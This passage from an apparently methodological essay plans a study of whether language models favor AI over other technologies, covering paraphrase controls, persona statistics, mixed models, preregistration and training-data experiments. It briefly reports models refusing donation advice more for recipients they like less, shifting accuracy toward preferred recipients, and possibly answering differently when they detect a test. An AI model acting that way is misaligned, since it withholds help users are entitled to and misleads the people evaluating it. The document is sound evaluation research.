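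They address this by pairing each meaningful edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, then testing whether the edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. They applied this method to an earlier study of how models advise patients. Only five of 120 tests showed a significant effect. All five involved adding colorful language to the patient's account, and all were in the smaller of two models. Repeating the same prompt is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit changed answers more than rerunning the same prompt did, but 12 of those effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

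The direction of the changes is better evidence of a lean than their number. Suppose a paraphrase changes 15 answers in 100, and so does replacing biotechnology with AI. If the paraphrase makes eight answers more favorable and seven less so, while the swap makes 14 more favorable and one less so, only the swap shows a lean. The title-swap test of salaries captures direction because it measures whether salaries shift up or down on average.

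Yang and colleagues recommend regression for this purpose. They asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cut the odds by about 40%. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that even this shift rarely reversed it. Counting only changed answers could miss a similar lean in favor of AI.

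A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the control too demanding and could hide a real lean. People would receive the paraphrases too, and if one changes their answers as well, it has probably changed the meaning and the researchers should drop it. Another limit is that the most sensitive statistics require the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Some commercial models don't provide these, so the researchers would have to use ratings and repeated runs with those models.

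Each question also needs a reversed version, such as whether AI will have a negative effect. Models can handle such reversals, at least in a related task. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had models score how much AI would help with various work tasks, using three wordings, and how resistant the same tasks were to AI. The resistance scores correlated negatively with the scores from all three wordings, as they should, but the correlation was much weaker for one wording (−0.33) than for the other two (both −0.75). Questions about rules would also need two versions, one describing the rule as a proposal and the other as current law.

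### Personas that share the same wordings

The researchers would ask every question of the default assistant and of a few assigned personas, such as an investor, a safety researcher and a translator. Personas create a statistical problem that Helm and Priebe (2026) describe in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. If 50 personas all receive the same five wordings, and one wording happens to make AI sound attractive, it may push most of the 50 in the same direction, and a standard test will treat their answers as independent evidence.

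To measure how often standard tests find a difference that isn't there, Helm and Priebe compared messages about buying sneakers with other messages about buying sneakers. A sound test should find a difference about 5% of the time. Under some conditions, the standard tests found one more than 80% of the time.

Their solution is to average over the personas first, giving one result per wording, and then check whether the wordings agree. The test flips the signs of these results at random and measures how often the flipped average is as large as the real one. Five wordings have only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and the two most extreme patterns always tie, so the p-value can't go below 2/32, or 6.25%. No result from five wordings can therefore be significant at the usual 5% level, however many personas are used. With ten wordings, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2%. For nearly every model they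 tried, 20 wordings with five runs each also detected a real difference more reliably than five wordings with 20 runs each.

### Opinions, advice and work

A model's opinion of AI matters most if it affects what the model does for users. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five leading models and 72 possible donation recipients. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in every pair. Then, in separate conversations that these answers couldn't influence, they asked the models for advice and gave them tasks.

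| Behavior | Did the model's preferences predict it? |
|---|---|
| Which of two recipients the user should donate to | Yes, in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| How to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Yes, in all five (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | Yes, in all five, with more refusals for less-preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions when correct answers earn money for a recipient | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear link in two |
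| Success on longer tasks with tools | No clear link in any model |

The first row is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. Splitting a sum of money is a better test, and the correlation was still high. The effect on accuracy was tiny. In one of the two models that did better for preferred recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. The test with longer tasks was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

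If AI is similar, a model that rates AI above biotechnology will probably recommend AI more often, but won't necessarily work harder for an AI company. The new study could test both by asking a model to advise a donor choosing between an AI institute and a biotechnology institute, then giving it the same task to do for each.

The opinion questions should be specific, too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad personality traits predict particular actions only weakly, even in people. So "Would you advise a student with these grades to study AI?" is a better question to pair with a test of career advice than "How do you feel about AI?"

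The study should also include choices that have consequences for the model's own work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work to real estate work. A model that chose an AI task over a real estate task might simply prefer technical work, so the study should pair each AI task with an equally technical task that isn't about AI.

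Wording may also affect opinions and choices to different degrees. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt moderately changed the values models reported, but their decisions in concrete situations stayed highly stable. Bo and colleagues found that ratings and bets leaned in opposite directions. The researchers should therefore analyze opinions and choices separately before comparing them.

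### Splitting the variation

With an adjusted lean for every combination of question, model, persona and framing, the researchers can fit a mixed model, a standard statistical tool for dividing variation among its sources:

lean = μ + *Q* + *M* + *P* + *F* + *QM* + ε

Here μ is the average lean over the whole study. *Q* is how far the lean on one question is above or below that average, and *M*, *P* and *F* are the corresponding differences for one model, one persona and one framing. *QM* covers cases where one model leans unusually far on one question, such as a model that is neutral about everything except AI degrees. ε is whatever is left, including chance differences between runs. The researchers could also add a term for language.

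"Mixed" means that some of these terms are treated as random and others as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions and wordings as random samples from a larger supply, and models as fixed, because researchers usually pick models on purpose. Personas would be fixed for the same reason.

The largest source of variation is hard to predict. When Messing had several models judge the safety of other models' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variation and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, the wording accounted for 22%, more than the work tasks being scored (14%). A pilot study would show where the variation lies before the researchers spend most of their budget.

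The split also determines how many questions the study needs. Suppose the adjusted lean typically varies by 0.3 points from question to question. With nine questions, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 and a margin of error of about ±0.2, so a lean of 0.2 would be borderline significant. Asking the same nine questions a thousand times each wouldn't reduce that margin, but using 36 questions would reduce it to about ±0.1.

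That calculation assumes that the researchers want to know about all similar questions, not only the ones they wrote. The claim that models lean toward AI is about that larger set. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to AI evaluation by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction for tests of ability. A model's score on a fixed set of questions can differ from its score on all similar questions, and the second score has a larger margin of error.

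Each combination also needs more than one run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that a single run can't separate random noise from real interactions between the parts of a test, and uses three runs.

Querying the models would be surprisingly cheap. Using 36 matched pairs for each of the five objects, in two directions and ten wordings, with four personas, three languages, three runs and 12 models, would produce about 3.1 million answers. Kauk paid about a cent per answer, so the total would be roughly $33,000. The human survey would probably cost more, even if each person answered only a small random selection of the questions.

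### Deciding in advance what would count

A study with this many combinations would give researchers many ways to get a result they wanted. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research that used models to label data, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. The researchers should publish their rules for selecting questions, their statistical model and their decision rules before collecting any answers.

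Slama and colleagues set a precedent by announcing in advance that an effect in two of their five models would count as weak evidence that it generalizes, three as moderate and four or more as strong. But their rule doesn't subtract models that show the opposite effect, so their accuracy result counted as weak evidence even though a third model showed the opposite pattern. A study of whether models lean in favor of AI should count the models that lean against it too.

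The rules might look like this, with the exact thresholds open to debate:

| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| A general lean | The average lean is at least 0.1 points and clearly different from zero. At least four of the five objects lean the same way and none clearly leans the other way. The direction holds in most models, in both directions of wording and in choices as well as opinions. |
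| A lean tied to certain questions | Some objects show a clear lean that survives rewording and recurs in most models, while others show none or lean the other way. *Q* accounts for much of the variation. |
| No stable lean | Ordinary changes of wording, persona or language often reverse the direction, even within one object and one model. |
| No meaningful lean | The margins of error for all five objects lie entirely between −0.1 and +0.1. |

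If each model is consistent but models disagree with one another, *M* will be large, which means the lean depends on the model. Results that fit none of these patterns should count as inconclusive. For example, an estimate near zero with a wide margin of error shows only that the study was too small.

Prediction would be a tougher test of a general lean. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicts models' decisions in one subject area from their decisions in two others. The new study could similarly use a model's lean on four objects to predict its lean on the fifth. If the models that express the most enthusiasm for AI degrees also express trust in AI decisions and the least concern about extinction, a general attitude is a plausible explanation. With only 12 models, this would be a rough check.

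### Finding the cause

None of this would show where a lean in favor of AI comes from. Slama and colleagues call for research on where in training models begin to act on their preferences, and the same matched questions could help locate that point for this lean.

One experiment would compare the pretrained and post-trained versions of the same model. People's answers are the same in both comparisons and cancel out, so this part doesn't even need a survey:

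effect of post-training = (AI − other technology) after post-training − (AI − other technology) before it

If a pretrained model rates AI 0.3 points below biotechnology and its post-trained version rates AI only 0.1 points below biotechnology, post-training raised AI's relative rating by 0.2 points. A pretrained model may not answer a direct question, so the researchers could put each question in a partly completed survey form and record the probability of each possible answer. They should give the post-trained version the same forms, because a change in format could also change the ratings.

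The other experiment would change the training text. Researchers would find the passages about AI in one corpus and have a language model write a favorable, a neutral and a hostile version of each, with the same facts, topics and length. They would then train separate models on each version of the corpus and ask them for their opinions of AI. Unlike the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, this would leave all the models with about the same knowledge of AI. The language model needs to write the neutral version too, rather than leaving the original passages in place, because machine-written text might have effects of its own.

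A shift in the models' opinions of AI but not of biotechnology would be good evidence that the portrayal of AI causes the lean. Giving all the models the same post-training would then show whether the shift persists. Tice and colleagues paid roughly $35,000 for a full training run, so nine runs, three for each version, would cost about $315,000. The models would also be small, and larger ones might respond differently.

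A cheaper alternative is to use existing models with public training data and estimate the opinions in that data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' views on US Supreme Court cases with surveys and pretraining corpora. The same approach could show whether a model's ratings of AI and biotechnology are closer to the public's or to those in its training text, though a match with the text wouldn't prove that the text caused the model's ratings.

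### Problems the design can't remove

Once the questions and answers are published, they can end up in training data. Kauk acknowledges that this may already have happened with the survey question on extinction. The researchers could publish half of their questions and keep the other half private. If later models lean differently on the two halves, training on the public half is a likely reason. A government program described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* similarly evaluates models on blind data. But sending a private question to a commercial model reveals it to the company, so some questions should go only to models the researchers can run themselves. Models may also detect that a survey is a test and answer it differently from a real user's question.

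The 12 models won't be independent, either. Kauk's statistical model includes a separate term for each developer, but that can't correct for training text that all the developers use. This doesn't matter for the claim that these 12 assistants lean toward AI, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the next generation of models will.

Finally, many of the questions have no correct answer. An adjusted lean of +0.2 would mean that models favor AI more than people do, relative to another technology. The models might be biased, or people might be too suspicious of AI, and the researchers couldn't tell which from this number alone. They could check the answers to some questions later. For example, they could ask both people and models how many students will complete AI and biotechnology degrees next year, then compare the answers with the records. For the risk of extinction, they could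 report only how far the models' answers differ from those of each group of people.
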